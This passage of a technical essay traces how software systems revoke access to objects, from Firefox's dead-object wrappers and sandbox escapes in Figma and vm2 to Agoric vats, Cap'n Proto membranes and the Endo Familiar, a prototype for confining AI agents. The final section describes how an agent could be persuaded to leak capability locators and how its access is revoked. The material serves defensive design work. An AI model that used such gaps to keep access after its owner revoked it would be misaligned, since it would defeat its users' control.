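When a function is called through a wrapper, Mozilla's code wraps the receiver, every argument and the result, much as Miller's E code does. Each compartment also keeps a table of its wrappers, keyed by the wrapped object. Unlike a library that relies on a WeakMap, the engine can iterate over the whole table.

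### Dead objects

Mozilla first used these tables for mass revocation in 2012, to save memory. A button on a web page refers to its document, the document to its window, and the window to everything else on the page. If an add-on stores a single button, the whole page stays in memory after the user closes the tab.

Mozilla's *Firefox 15 plugs the add-on leaks* (2012) reports that leaks of this kind made up at least 90% of the add-on leaks its developers had seen. They had found leaks in the four most popular add-ons, including Adblock Plus and Firebug, and in some very simple ones. Dozens of add-on authors had fixed their code with Mozilla's help, but there were thousands of add-ons, and Mozilla's review rules didn't apply to those hosted elsewhere. Kyle Huey, a Mozilla engineer, proposed that the browser find and cut the stale references itself.

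Suppose an add-on stores a button from a shop's page:

    const button = page.document.getElementById("buy");
    button.parentNode;      // works

    // the user closes the tab

    button.parentNode;      // TypeError: can't access dead object

The add-on still has the wrapper but can no longer use it to reach the object. In *What does “can’t access dead object” mean?* (2012), Mozilla told users that the error meant Firefox had behaved correctly, but that the add-on probably wouldn't work properly.

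Mozilla discussed the design in the bug report *Remove support for Chrome -> Content leaks*, where "chrome" means the browser's own privileged code, not Google's browser. When a page closes, the engine finds the wrappers that privileged code holds for the page's objects. It removes each wrapper's link to its object and replaces the wrapper's handler with one that throws an error on every access. Wrappers for the tab's window, however, keep working when the user moves to another page in the same tab, and the engine cuts them only when the tab closes.

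The function has since become more general. Rewritten in outline as JavaScript, the version in Mozilla's source code as of September 2025 does this:

    function cutWrappers(shouldSearch, page, barNewOnes) {
      if (barNewOnes) page.barred = true;
      for (const compartment of allCompartments) {
        if (!shouldSearch(compartment)) continue;
        for (const [object, wrapper] of compartment.wrappers) {
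          if (object.page !== page) continue;
          compartment.wrappers.delete(object);
          makeDead(wrapper);
        }
      }
    }

This combines the two methods of revoking a membrane. The loop kills each existing wrapper and releases the page's memory, and the flag covers objects returned by calls still in progress. One call to the function does both, without help from the add-on. Vincent's mass revocation proposal would let ordinary JavaScript programs do something similar.

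### What Mozilla measured

Mozilla's developers tested six add-ons that they knew leaked, using one Firefox build from just before the change and another from a few days after it. One of the add-ons, LoL, kept every page the user had ever opened. None of the six leaked in the later build.

A larger test ran Firefox 14 and Firefox 15 with the same old version of McAfee SiteAdvisor, an add-on that rates the safety of websites. Mozilla opened 150 popular sites in separate tabs, closed them all and measured the memory still in use. Firefox 14 was using 4.8 times as much as Firefox 15.

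To measure the effect in ordinary use, Mozilla counted "ghost windows" among people running test versions of Firefox on Windows in April and May 2012. A ghost window is a sign that a closed page may still be in memory. The average fell from between three and four to less than one. In the worst 5% of measurements, the count was typically at least 15 or 20 before the change and at least two after it. Mozilla said the average didn't reach zero partly because some ghost windows are false alarms.

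These results show that the cut reliably releases memory, but Mozilla wasn't testing whether the cut could stop an attacker. These add-ons had full control of the browser, so a hostile one could have copied a page's contents while the page was open, or reached the user's files without using the page.

### What the cut broke and what it missed

An early objection was that cutting references would hide leaks that developers should fix. A Mozilla developer replied that fixing add-ons one at a time was endless and called cutting references the "pragmatic solution".

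A more practical complaint came from an add-on author whose code removed an element from a page and later checked whether the element still had a parent. The check threw an error, although he thought he had already separated the element from the page. Removing an element doesn't separate it, because web standards require every element to keep a reference to its document. Mozilla's developers admitted that killing the element violated those standards. They could have made this one check work on dead objects, but they preferred an immediate error because an author might otherwise mistake the dead object for a usable element and meet a more obscure error later.

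For the same reason, the original cut left references held by ordinary web pages intact. Cutting those "breaks the web", according to a comment in the code. If a page keeps an element from another page that has since closed, it can still use that element and everything reachable from it. The cut fails the reference standard because it deliberately skips some holders.

In another Mozilla bug report, a developer said that errors from dead objects also kept stopping cleanup code in the add-on developers' own toolkit when it ran after a page had gone. The first version of the cut created a new leak in some add-ons built with older versions of the toolkit. Mozilla's *Additional update on leaky add-ons* (2012) says that Huey fixed this by delaying the cut slightly. A short delay does no harm when the aim is to save memory, but it would give an attacker more time.

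Other gaps arose because the engine searched too few places. Greasemonkey, an add-on that runs users' scripts on web pages, held references to pages in a sandbox with fewer privileges than the browser's own code. The engine searched only compartments with full privileges, so it missed those references and every closed tab stayed in memory. In Mozilla's *NukeCrossCompartmentWrappers should nuke wrappers from expanded principals to principals they subsume*, the developer who traced the fault proposed extending the search to such sandboxes.

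Cutting references in one direction was also not enough. When Firefox destroyed an add-on's sandbox or frame, code inside it often kept trying to use objects outside. An earlier repair gave that code a wrapper that refused every operation. This stopped the code from affecting the rest of the browser but kept the outside objects in memory. Mozilla's *Return DeadObjectProxy when attempting to wrap object for a nuked compartment* records the fuller repair for Firefox 53 and 54. The browser now cuts the wrappers leading into and out of the destroyed compartment, stops scripts from running in it, and returns a dead object whenever something tries to create a new wrapper across its boundary. This is much closer to what Alice wants when she revokes Bob's access. Firefox does not go this far for ordinary navigation, because the user may press the back button and need the page again.

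Mozilla later removed some of these boundaries. De Mooij (2018), in *Same-compartment realms*, explained that a compartment had both held one page's global object and acted as a kind of security membrane. Wrappers between pages of the same site added little security and sometimes slowed the browser badly. Under *Bug 1357862 (same-compartment-realms)*, Mozilla therefore merged the compartments of related pages from the same site in Firefox 67 and 68. Objects in those pages can now refer to each other directly, without wrappers that the engine could cut, so closing one page cannot revoke the other's references to its objects.

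### Figma gives plugins their own engine

Figma runs in the browser, and outside developers write plugins for it that work on users' designs. When Figma launched plugins in 2019, it isolated them with the Realms shim, a library from Agoric, which builds secure JavaScript systems. The library ran each plugin in the browser's own JavaScript engine but was meant to keep it from reaching Figma's objects.

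On 14 September 2019, someone published a way out of the sandbox on GitHub. Researchers found others over the next week. Warner (2019), in *Realms-shim Security Updates*, counted four critical bugs in the Realms shim and SES, another of Agoric's libraries. Figma stopped approving new plugins on the first day and installed Agoric's first fix on the 17th. A day later it blocked updates to existing plugins, because an update reached all users immediately. Its audit of published plugins found no sign that any had exploited the flaws.

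All of the flaws described in Figma's *An update on plugin security* (2019) belong to one class, in which the library treated an object from outside the sandbox as one from inside, or the reverse. This could happen because both kinds of object were in the same JavaScript engine, where any variable can hold either kind and a reference works wherever it ends up. If the boundary code fails to wrap an outside object on even one path into the sandbox, the plugin receives a working reference to it.

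Figma had prepared an alternative and switched to it on 25 September. Plugins now run in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine written in C. Figma compiles it to WebAssembly, a low-level code format that browsers can run. QuickJS stores a plugin's objects as bytes in its own block of memory. The browser's objects have a different form, so Figma's code can't hand one over by accident. To give a plugin access to a design, the code has to translate the plugin's request into an operation on the design and translate the result back.

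A separate engine narrows the boundary. The programmers can concentrate on the functions that Figma chose to offer, whereas in a shared engine the boundary code must handle every object that a plugin might reach and every language feature that might carry a reference. Revocation is also simpler, at least in principle. If Figma discards a plugin's engine, it discards every reference the plugin held, without having to find them first. Changes that the plugin has already made to the design remain.

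Some plugins ran more slowly on the new engine, and their developers could no longer use the browser's built-in debugger, which had worked without extra effort under the Realms shim. Even after Agoric had fixed all the bugs, Figma kept the new engine, calling it "intrinsically more secure", but left open a return to the earlier approach once it had matured.

A separate engine doesn't make the functions themselves safe. Positive Technologies' *Zero-click RCE in Figma Desktop* (2026) summarises an attack on Figma's desktop program that began when the plugin interface accepted a harmful object.

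### vm2's record

vm2 lets a Node.js program, the host, run code that it doesn't trust, the guest. Both run in the same engine and the same process, with proxies between them. The boundary has to stop a guest that is trying to take over the host, which is a much harder job than preventing leaks from careless add-ons.

The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert* lists seven earlier escapes from the sandbox, one with a 2022 identifier and six from 2023. After the last of these, in July 2023, the maintainer, Patrik Simek, announced he was discontinuing the project. The project resumed in late 2025, and its security page again described version 3 as actively maintained.

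Another escape followed in January 2026, rated 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for vulnerability severity. The heise online article *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reported an update to the library, which readers might have thought was discontinued.

About a dozen more critical flaws became public that spring. VPN Central's *Critical vm2 flaws let attackers escape Node.js sandboxes and run host commands* reported that some had the maximum severity score of 10 and that one bypassed an earlier fix. It advised users to update and to isolate untrusted code more strongly.

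OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026), published on 4 May in a public vulnerability database, describes an escape in which the guest obtains the host's `process` object and uses it to run commands on the host machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-47210* (2026) followed on 12 June, again with a score of 9.8, and version 3.11.4 fixes it. vm2 is maintained again, and its maintainers fix reported vulnerabilities, but its history gives little reason to expect that the latest escape was the last.

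Figma described this class of failure, in which a host object reaches the guest without a wrapper. One such object can be enough to defeat the membrane, because it may hold references to others that the guest can follow without going through a proxy.

New language features help explain why the failures recur. Both OSV records involve WebAssembly features that only some versions of the runtime provide. Guests in vm2 run ordinary JavaScript and can use much of what the installed version of Node.js offers, so an upgrade can add a route between host and guest that the existing proxies don't cover.

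### References that were never wrapped

For revocation, an unwrapped reference is worse than a wrapper that permits too much. Alice can still switch off the second. Suppose that a mistake in the small JavaScript membrane has given Bob her bare directory, which he stores as `leaked`:

    revoke();           // Alice

    dirW.latest;        // TypeError
    leaked.latest;      // returns the bare draft

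Bob can keep collecting bare references after the revocation, because everything he reads through `leaked` arrives unwrapped. Alice gets no warning, since her call to `revoke` succeeds and the wrapper she gave him fails as it should if she tests it. The membrane's tables don't help her either, because they list only the objects it wrapped.

Firefox's method has the same limit. The engine finds references to cut by searching its wrapper tables, which would not list a bare reference in the wrong compartment. A software update only prevents new leaks. To remove a host object that a vm2 guest already holds, the operator has to end the process, but this doesn't undo commands the guest has run or stop other programs it has started.

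Two more bugs appeared in the Realms shim on 4 and 7 October 2019, within days of the release that fixed the first four. Agoric responded by fixing both and announcing that it was retiring the library in favour of a simpler one with a smaller attack surface (Warner, 2019, *Realms and Evaluator Shim Security*).

The argument for this approach is that lockdown, which freezes the built-in objects, prevents a guest from tampering with the functions that the boundary code uses. If the host then offers only a few functions, most of them returning plain data, a reviewer can list every place where a reference might cross and check that the code wraps it. On this view, vm2 shows how hard it is to cover nearly all of a changing language, but provides little evidence about a membrane around a short list of hardened objects.

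That is a good argument, and it fits the proof by Swasey and colleagues, whose language was small enough for them to show that everything crossing their membrane was safe. But the lockdown code itself can still contain mistakes. The critical bugs of September 2019 affected SES too, and GitLab's advisory database has a 2022 entry for SES that covers every version before 0.16.0.

Firefox puts the wrappers in the engine, which avoids relying on a library to intercept every operation, but the boundary then depends on the engine having no serious bugs. Sharma, Balaji and colleagues (*Mohabi*, 2026) built a version of Firefox that runs the whole JavaScript engine in a sandbox, so that such bugs can't affect the rest of the browser.

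## Revocation between separate processes: Agoric's vats and Cap'n Proto

Figma's separate engine prevents leaks because an object in one engine can't refer directly to an object in another. Agoric runs every program on its blockchain platform this way. Its runtime, SwingSet, divides programs into vats, each with its own event loop, message queue, call stack and heap of objects. (According to a revision of Agoric's documentation, which renames them "workers", the name "vat" comes from the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment.) Objects in the same vat can call each other directly, while objects in different vats can exchange only asynchronous messages. The division is meant to prevent one user from stopping another user's code and to prevent a program from being called again while it is halfway through a task, reasons Agoric gives that are unrelated to revocation.

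### The kernel's tables

Agoric's *SwingSet Vat* compares the design to an operating system. Vats run on a kernel like ordinary processes. A vat sends a message by making a system call and receives messages through a function it registers when it starts.

A memory address from one process means nothing in another. The receiving process therefore needs a stand-in for the object, as ezyang (2013) points out. In SwingSet, the stand-in is based on a short label. For each vat, the kernel keeps a table called a c-list (capability list), which matches the vat's labels to the kernel's own names for objects.

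Suppose that Alice's directory is in vat A and Bob is in vat B. When Bob opens a file, the kernel does the following:

1. Vat B sends `open("budget.txt")` to the object it knows as `o-60`.
2. The kernel finds `o-60` in vat B's table, sees that it stands for `ko31`, and delivers the message to vat A, where the same object has the label `o+5`.
3. Vat A answers with the file, which it labels `o+6`.
4. The kernel names the file `ko32`, adds it to both tables, and gives vat B the label `o-61`.

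The tables then contain these entries:

| Object | Kernel's name | Label in vat A | Label in vat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory | `ko31` | `o+5` | `o-60` |
| File | `ko32` | `o+6` | `o-61` |

Each message carries its references in a list, separate from its text. The kernel translates only the list, so Bob gains no access by writing "ko32" in the text. The attack on Tahoe-LAFS, where access rights were text, doesn't work here.

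The tables do much of what a membrane does. Every reference between vats goes through them, in both directions, and each vat's label for an object stays the same while that vat holds it. If Bob sends the file back to vat A, the kernel turns `o-61` into `o+6`, so Alice's code receives its own file. Miller's E membrane did not turn returning references back into the originals in this way.

But a vat has one table for everything it has been given, rather than one per grant as with membranes. If Dana has given Bob a printer, it appears in the same table as Alice's directory, and nothing marks which entries came from Alice. If Bob sends the file to Ted in vat T, the kernel adds an entry for `ko32` to vat T's table. That entry doesn't depend on Bob's, so Ted would still have the file even if everything in Bob's table were deleted. With a membrane, Ted would have received a wrapper that Alice could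 still switch off.

A vat's entry for another vat's object normally disappears when the vat no longer needs it. The kernel regularly prompts each vat to collect its garbage (warner, 2024, *fix(swingset): use "dirt" to schedule vat reap/bringOutYourDead*), and the vat can then drop labels that nothing inside it refers to. The default interval of 1 is mainly for testing, and real applications use about 200. Alice can't use this process to take anything away from Bob, because it removes only what his vat no longer refers to.

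### Revoking one object or ending a whole vat

To revoke access to a single object, Alice can put a caretaker in her own vat and send Bob a reference to the caretaker. His table then has an entry for the caretaker but not for the directory. If the directory is in the same vat as the caretaker, the check and the forwarding happen within one event, which avoids the race that the model checkers found. The caretaker still leaks, because when `open` returns a bare file, the kernel gives Bob a label for it as it would for any other object.

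Software upgrades complicate revocation. When a contract's code is replaced, Agoric's "baggage" store preserves the state and behaviour of the contract's objects, and their identity as other vats see it. To survive an upgrade, a caretaker must keep both its target and its switch in lasting storage. If its programmer saved only the target and let the new code set the switch to "on", the upgrade would restore access that Alice had revoked.

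Alice can also end a whole vat. The program that creates a vat receives a reference to the vat's main object and a separate administrative object, whose `terminateWithFailure` method destroys the vat. This is the same division as between caretaker and revoker. Other vats may still hold references to the dead vat's objects, but every message they send to those objects fails. Before the kernel confirms the termination to Alice, it rejects any promise that the dead vat was supposed to resolve, so code waiting for an answer gets an error instead of waiting forever. The kernel can delete the vat's stored records gradually afterwards, since a large vat may have many.

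Terminating Bob's vat takes away all his authority, including the printer Dana gave him. Ted still has the file, though, and messages Bob's vat has already sent still arrive. Terminating Alice's vat would cut off Bob and Ted, but it would also destroy the directory.

A better option is for Alice to create a third vat that contains only a membrane and give Bob access through that. Terminating this vat disables every wrapper at once, rejects the promises it had yet to resolve, and leaves the directory intact. This works only if the membrane's code wraps everything. If it passes Bob an unwrapped file by mistake, the kernel gives him a label that leads straight to vat A, and that label still works after the membrane's vat is terminated.

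### Electronic money behind a boundary

Wrapping everything isn't always right, and Agoric's electronic money is an example. Agoric keeps money in objects called purses and payments, each of which holds an amount of some asset. A purse stays with its owner, and a payment carries money from one purse to another. The issuer, which runs the currency, keeps a ledger of valid payments and their amounts. When somebody deposits a payment, the issuer's code looks the object up in the ledger, credits the purse and removes the entry, so nobody can deposit it twice. A forged payment is worthless because it isn't in the ledger.

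Suppose Alice gives Bob a caretaker, `purse2`, for a purse that holds 500 units. Bob also has a purse of his own from the same issuer. In the code below, `E(x).m()` sends the message `m` to an object that may be in another vat:

    const payment = await E(purse2).withdraw(hundred);   // Bob

    revoke();                                            // Alice

    await E(purse2).withdraw(hundred);                   // fails
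    await E(bobPurse).deposit(payment);                  // succeeds

The caretaker stops Bob's second withdrawal, but it can't control the payment he already has. Once Bob deposits that payment, the money is in a purse that Alice can't reach.

Until Bob deposits the payment, Alice may still be able to get the money back. Agoric's purses normally keep a record of withdrawn but unused payments, and the `recoverAll` method returns that money to the purse. If Alice's call to `recoverAll` reaches the issuer before Bob's deposit does, Bob's payment becomes worthless. If his deposit arrives first, she can't recover the money. This remedy depends on the issuer's ledger, a kind of central checkpoint that object references usually don't need.

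With a membrane around the purse, Bob receives a wrapper for each payment:

    const paymentW = await E(purseW).withdraw(hundred);

    await E(bobPurse).deposit(paymentW);                 // fails
    await E(purseW).deposit(paymentW);                   // succeeds

The first deposit fails even though Alice hasn't revoked anything. The issuer is outside the membrane, and its ledger lists the real payment, not the wrapper. Because the issuer checks which object it has received, the wrapper looks like a forgery even though it forwards messages faithfully. In the second deposit, the membrane removes the wrapper as it passes back through, and the money returns to Alice's purse.

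If Alice wanted Bob to pay a supplier, this is a defect, because no supplier could deposit the wrapper Bob offers. It wouldn't help much if the issuer did accept wrappers, because a supplier who accepted one would have to trust Alice not to revoke it.

If Alice wanted Bob to move money between her savings and spending purses, both behind the membrane, the failure is what she needs. Bob can make those transfers but can't deposit her money anywhere else. If she revokes his access between a withdrawal and a deposit, the real payment is still on her side, where `recoverAll` can collect it.

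She could also put the issuer behind the membrane. Bob could then ask it for a new purse and deposit his payment there, because the membrane would unwrap both objects. But his new purse would also be behind the membrane, so he would lose it and the money in it when she revoked his access. If nobody on her side had kept a reference to that purse, she couldn't reach the money either.

For ordinary spending, the membrane must let payments out unwrapped and wrap everything else. Revocation then stops further withdrawals but doesn't take back money that Bob has already paid out.

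### The membrane in Cap'n Proto

Cap'n Proto, a system for calling objects in other processes, has a membrane in its C++ library that allows such exceptions. Its programmers call a reference to an object a capability. The comments in Sandstorm's *membrane.h* (2015) explain that the owner supplies a policy object, which decides what happens to each call across the membrane:

- If the policy returns nothing, the call goes ahead, and the library wraps every capability in its arguments and results.
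- If it returns another capability, the call goes there instead, and the library wraps nothing.
- If it throws an exception, the call fails.

For the purse, the policy could redirect `withdraw` to a small object that makes the withdrawal and returns the bare payment. The policy should not return the real purse as the new destination. According to the comments, this breaks the membrane, because every capability in the call would then cross unwrapped.

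The policy has separate rules for calls into and out of the membrane, and Sandstorm strongly recommends that they match. Otherwise promises can behave inconsistently. For example, Bob might call an object that Carol has promised him before the promise resolves to an object on his own side of the membrane. Those early calls enter the membrane and leave it again, so the policy can block them at either crossing. Once the promise resolves, his calls no longer cross the membrane, so the policy can't block them.

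Like the JavaScript membrane, Cap'n Proto's version unwraps an object that returns to its own side, so a reference that Bob passes back to Carol survives the revocation. According to the comments, this lets Bob create "long-term irrevocable connections" but suits most programs. One program that needs this behaviour is Agoric's issuer, which has to recognise its own payments.

The membrane suits an owner who has lost track of what she gave out. Diago (2020), in *Object capabilities and disposal when trying to log out users from a server*, asked how an administrator could log out every player on his game server. The server gave each player an object at login and kept no reference to it. Kenton Varda, who answers for the project on its mailing list, recommended a membrane. In outline:

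    P = new promise

    policy.onRevoked():   return a branch of P
    at login:             return membrane(service, policy)
    logoutAllUsers():     reject P with "disconnected"
                          P = new promise, for later logins

The policy's `onRevoked` method gives the library a promise, and the membrane shuts down when the server rejects that promise. The programmer adds the membrane once, at login, and the library wraps any room or match that a player obtains afterwards, so the server doesn't need a list of players or what they hold. Because all the players share one promise, this code can't log out just one of them. That would require a separate promise and policy for each player.

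The Haskell version's `makeRevocable` is simpler to use. According to Hackage's *Capnp.Rpc.Revoke*, the `revoke` action it returns is a memory transaction, so a program can revoke access and update its own records in one indivisible step. In C++, a gap between the two has caused crashes.

### Calls under way

A caretaker only stops new calls. According to Cap'n Proto's documentation, revocation would also cancel all outstanding calls. Reeve (2023), a user of version 8.0.0, reported in *Correctly revoking capabilities holding onto resources* that it didn't always cancel them.

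Reeve's program gave clients access to resources in memory. When it had to destroy a resource, it revoked the membrane and then freed the memory. Some calls that had started earlier carried on regardless, read the freed memory and crashed the program. After studying the library's code, he described three cases:

| Bob's call | After revocation |
|---|---|
| Made before revocation | Bob eventually gets an error, but the code may still run |
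| New, through a capability he already had | Fails |
| New, through a capability he receives afterwards | Fails, because the library substitutes a dead one |

Reeve was unsure whether the second case allowed a race, because he did not know whether the library would always process the revocation before the new call.

Varda confirmed the problem. The server revokes the membrane by rejecting a promise, but the library's handling of that rejection waits in the event loop's queue, where other work may run first. He said there is "no explicit guarantee of when it's safe to assume revocation has occurred". To be sure that it has, a program must wait until the library has destroyed the affected objects. Varda had run into the problem a couple of times himself and had used workarounds.

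He proposed that membranes use `Canceler`, a class in the library beneath Cap'n Proto that cancels work immediately. Connecting it to the existing promise wouldn't help, because that reaction would also have to wait its turn. Reeve instead wrote a draft that checked the policy on each new call, but found a different flaw in it. If a program later marked the policy as no longer revoked, all the old capabilities would work again. Miller's gate is designed to do this, but Reeve considered it undesirable here. Varda suggested notifying each wrapper of the cancellation so that it could disable itself permanently.

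In his exchange with Karp, Rice warned that built-in revocation is easy to specify too loosely, and that moving it from applications into a shared system doesn't remove the complexity. Reeve's crashes support Rice's warning. Reeve used the membrane for its intended purpose and still had to add a flag and a canceler by hand.

Even immediate cancellation can stop only code that is written to be interruptible. *Avoid errors from asynchronous (non-c++) clients*, a change to the library that Bitcoin Core uses with Cap'n Proto, fixed a crash that occurred when a client disconnected during a call. The server now checks whether the client has cancelled the call, but only after the method returns, so the method still does all its work and cancellation affects only what happens to the result.

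Cancelling a call doesn't undo its effects either. If Bob has asked the issuer to deposit a payment and the deposit has gone through, cancelling the request leaves the money in Bob's purse. Alice would need a refund, which is a new transaction that requires access to that purse.

The table compares the outcomes for Bob and for those he has shared his access with:

| | Caretaker | Terminating Bob's vat | Cap'n Proto membrane |
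|---|---|---|---|
| New calls by Bob | Fail | Bob can't make any | Fail |
| A file that Bob opened and gave to Ted | Still works | Still works | Fails |
| A call under way | Runs, and Bob gets the answer | Runs, but Bob can't receive the answer | Bob gets an error, but the code may run |
| Work already done | Remains | Remains | Remains |

### Cloudflare's use of the library

Varda wrote to Reeve from a Cloudflare address, and the company relies heavily on KJ, the code beneath Cap'n Proto that includes `Canceler`. Copes's *How workerd, the Cloudflare Workers runtime, is built* describes the program that runs customers' JavaScript on Cloudflare's servers. Workerd uses KJ for promises, networking and deciding which code owns each object, and its configuration files are in Cap'n Proto's format. This is good evidence that KJ works at scale, but it doesn't establish that Cloudflare revokes access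 with membranes.

Cloudflare has also released Cap'n Web, a small JavaScript library based on the same object-capability model. The client and the server can call each other, and either can send functions as well as data. The receiver of a function gets a reference that it can keep and call, so an owner who wants to revoke all access at once needs a membrane, as in a single program.

### The time a revocation takes to arrive

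Between machines, the position of the switch affects what Alice can stop. Suppose that the caretaker or membrane is on Carol's machine. Alice sends her revocation at time *t*<sub>A</sub>, and it takes *d*<sub>A</sub> to arrive. Bob sends a call at time *t*<sub>B</sub>, which takes *d*<sub>B</sub>. Carol's machine accepts his call if it arrives first:

*t*<sub>B</sub> + *d*<sub>B</sub> < *t*<sub>A</sub> + *d*<sub>A</sub>

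If Alice's revocation message takes 300 milliseconds to arrive and Bob's messages take 20, Bob keeps his access for 280 milliseconds after she sends it. A program that makes a thousand calls a second could make 280 more calls in that time.

Alice could keep the switch on her own machine, where it takes effect almost at once, but she still couldn't take back a call she had already forwarded to Carol. Every call would also have to travel through her machine, and Bob would lose access whenever it was down. Karp lists resilience, performance, cost and resource use among his concerns about caretakers.

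Cap'n Proto's protocol lets calls avoid the detour through Alice's machine. In implementations that support three-way connections, Bob's machine connects directly to Carol's after Alice introduces them, according to the protocol file on Hackage. Bob's calls then no longer depend on Alice's machine, but she can't block them there. To revoke access later, she must keep a membrane in the path or have one on Carol's side.

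Network failures make the delay unpredictable. In Karp's discussion, Miller contrasts two ways of handling them. In E, a reference to an object on another machine breaks permanently if the connection is silent for too long. A program can keep a second, long-lived kind of reference, which it uses only to obtain a fresh connection. Agoric follows Waterken, another object-capability system, which treats a crashed machine as a slow one and delivers every message exactly once, however long that takes.

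In E, if the caretaker is on Alice's machine and that machine stops responding, Bob's reference breaks and he loses access, which is the safe outcome. If the caretaker is on Carol's machine, Bob can keep using his reference while Alice is disconnected. Alice can see from her broken reference that something is wrong, and she can reconnect and send the revocation again. In Waterken, she never has to resend it, but she can't tell whether a delayed message will arrive soon or in a week, and Bob keeps his access until it arrives.

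Alice can limit the damage in either system by arranging beforehand for access to lapse unless she renews it, which is Rice's dead man's switch. If Carol's machine requires a renewal every ten minutes, Bob can keep his access for at most ten minutes after the last renewal arrives. But he also loses it whenever Alice is out of contact for that long, even if she didn't want to revoke it.

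## The Endo Familiar: revoking what an AI agent holds

When a client runs on the owner's own machine, the owner can revoke its access without sending a command across a network. The Endo Familiar, a prototype from 2026, gives AI agents this kind of access. It is the user interface of Endo. In a reply to Karp and Rice, Miller describes Endo as a full system in the style of E, with hardened JavaScript inside each process and OCapN carrying messages between machines.

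Endo's main part is a daemon, a program that runs in the background. According to Endo's package description, the daemon runs guest programs in separate worker processes and manages each user's storage and computing. A guest requests access through a public interface, and the user has to answer through a private one.

The Decentralized Cooperation Foundation, which supports Endo's engineers, has published its own page on the demonstration, *Containing AI Agents*. Shreves (2026), in *The Instagram Hack Was an AI Confinement Failure*, cites that page and goes through the steps. The agent starts with the ability to read one instruction document and nothing else. The user then gives it, one at a time:

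- the ability to write to one designated file
- the ability to count the letters in a string, by running code in a compartment
- a view of one directory
- a second directory, on another machine, whose contents it summarises

The compartment holds only what the user put there, so the letter-counting code can't open a file even if the agent writes code to open one. The agent doesn't distinguish the remote second directory from a local one, because it sends the same messages to a reference wherever the object is.

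### Names that the agent chooses

People and agents in the Familiar handle capabilities through *pet names*, private names that each holder picks. If Alice gives the agent, Bob, a directory she calls `accounts`, Bob may call it `ledgers`. Kris Kowal, one of Endo's developers, explains in *String processing errors* (2026) that a message can carry a proposed name for a capability, but the agent can ignore it.

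Each name corresponds to a *locator*, a string that looks like a web address and identifies the capability. Bob cannot turn a locator into a working reference, but he could copy it into a message to somebody who can, and a language model can be persuaded to copy text. Kowal therefore makes agents work with pet names, so they don't need to see locators. He has seen other systems scramble API keys (passwords for programs) instead, and he compares that scrambling to a c-list.

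This prevents the leak that Stefan and Mitchell exploited in Tahoe-LAFS only as long as no locators appear in anything else Bob can read, including Alice's files.

### Revoking by deleting names

In the Familiar, Alice revokes access by deleting names. Suppose the daemon holds three names for her directory:

    Alice   accounts        -> directory
    Alice   archive/2026    -> directory
    Bob     ledgers         -> directory

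After she deletes `accounts`, the directory still has two names, so the daemon keeps it and Bob can keep reading. In his reply to Karp and Rice, Kowal concedes that deleting one pet name "isn't necessarily sufficient" to end the live reference. His remedy is a screen that lists every local name leading to the same capability, with a "delete all" button.

That screen matters because Alice has to find every name for the directory. With a membrane, she can revoke all of Bob's references at once without knowing how many he has. Here, if she misses `archive/2026`, she gets no error or warning, and the name she deleted is gone from her list, so the revocation appears to have worked. The daemon that runs Bob presumably also stores his own name for the directory, `ledgers`. If that name also counts, Bob can keep the directory alive by not deleting it, so "Delete all" must be able to remove the client's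 names too.

The button may also take away more than Alice wants. If she has also given the directory to Dave, then she, Bob and Dave all lose it. Miller would prefer what he calls selective revocation, in which Alice can cut off Bob without cutting off Dave. He names two earlier systems as models: SCoopFS, for sharing files, and Horton, a protocol that tracks which party is responsible for each request. Kowal's version is to delete individual entries on the same screen.

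Alice can easily revoke Bob's or Dave's access by deleting his entry. This works less well if Bob has passed the directory to Ted. In a chain of caretakers, Ted's access runs through Bob's, so revoking Bob's access also ends Ted's. But if Ted has a name that leads straight to the directory, Alice must recognise his entry and delete it separately. To do that, she needs to know that Ted got the directory from Bob, and a plain list of names wouldn't include that information.

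Miller thought full revocation arguably had the simpler interface. On 25 February 2026, when Endo's users had neither full nor selective revocation, he wrote that he expected full revocation soon and selective revocation "much later". Kowal replied an hour later that he thought both would come soon.

### Ending the live reference

Removing names must also affect programs that are already using the capability. In the same reply to Karp and Rice, Kowal describes this using a reference count, which tracks what still keeps a capability in place. When enough names have been removed, the count falls far enough for Endo to reap the live reference and any open sessions that expose it. These sessions are connections over CapTP, the protocol the daemon uses to exchange messages.

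Bob might be reading `ledgers` over such a session when the last name is removed. Endo then closes the session, and Bob's next call fails. A session can carry references to many objects, so Bob may also lose access that nobody meant to revoke.

This reverses ordinary garbage collection, in which an object survives as long as some running program refers to it. Here the directory can be collected even while an open session is using it, and the session ends too.

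A daemon that can revoke anything with a name saves programmers from having to make each thing revocable by hand. Chris Hibbert, who also took part in the exchange with Karp and Rice, had used several capability systems in which passing on read-only access was trivial but revocation was not. To make access revocable, the programmer had to write a second wrapper and return two objects, one to use and one to manage. In a strictly typed language, the programmer often had to coordinate with the author of the original object too. Subsystems handled this in different ways, "if at all".

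Rice objected that a system-wide mechanism can create new needs, such as irrevocability. He might have in mind cases like Agoric's payments, where a supplier who has been paid doesn't want the money to vanish when Alice deletes a name. A programmer who writes a membrane by hand can decide case by case what should be revocable, but a system-wide mechanism would need a way to mark the exceptions.

### Ending a process or switching off wrappers

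Revoking access with a membrane depends on wrapping every reference, whereas Endo's method depends on finding every name. Alice can also terminate Bob's worker, a feature the daemon provides for dealing with unhealthy workers.

| | Membrane | Terminating Bob's worker |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the cutoff | Alice uses the switch | Alice ends the process |
| Bob's running code | Continues, and gets errors | Stops |
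| A bare reference that slipped through to Bob | Still works | Disappears with his process |
| A printer that Dana lent Bob | Still works | His worker loses it too |

Termination is most effective where membranes have failed most seriously, as with the vm2 guest that already holds an unwrapped host object. But it doesn't delete Bob's name for the directory, so Alice has to remove that as well, or a new worker may regain access to the directory. Termination also partly meets the activity standard. It immediately stops a loop that is copying or computing in Bob's worker, whereas disabling a wrapper affects the loop only if it makes another call through the membrane. But anything Bob has already asked another program to do continues.

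Closing a session is a weaker cutoff than ending a worker. A disconnected program loses the references it used over that session but can keep computing on what it has read. Disconnecting is probably all the daemon can do to a holder on somebody else's machine. If Ted's computer has its own connection to the one that stores the files, closing Alice's connection to Ted doesn't affect his access to them.

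Deleting names can leave access in place, much as a missed wrapper does. Suppose Bob opens one file in the directory and passes only that file to Ted, who runs in another worker on Alice's machine. Kowal's screen lists the names that lead to one locator, so if the file has its own locator, the directory's list won't include Ted's name for the file. Ending Bob's worker won't remove Ted's access either, because Ted runs in a different one. Unless the system also tracks that the file came from the directory, Alice has to find Ted's name and delete it separately.

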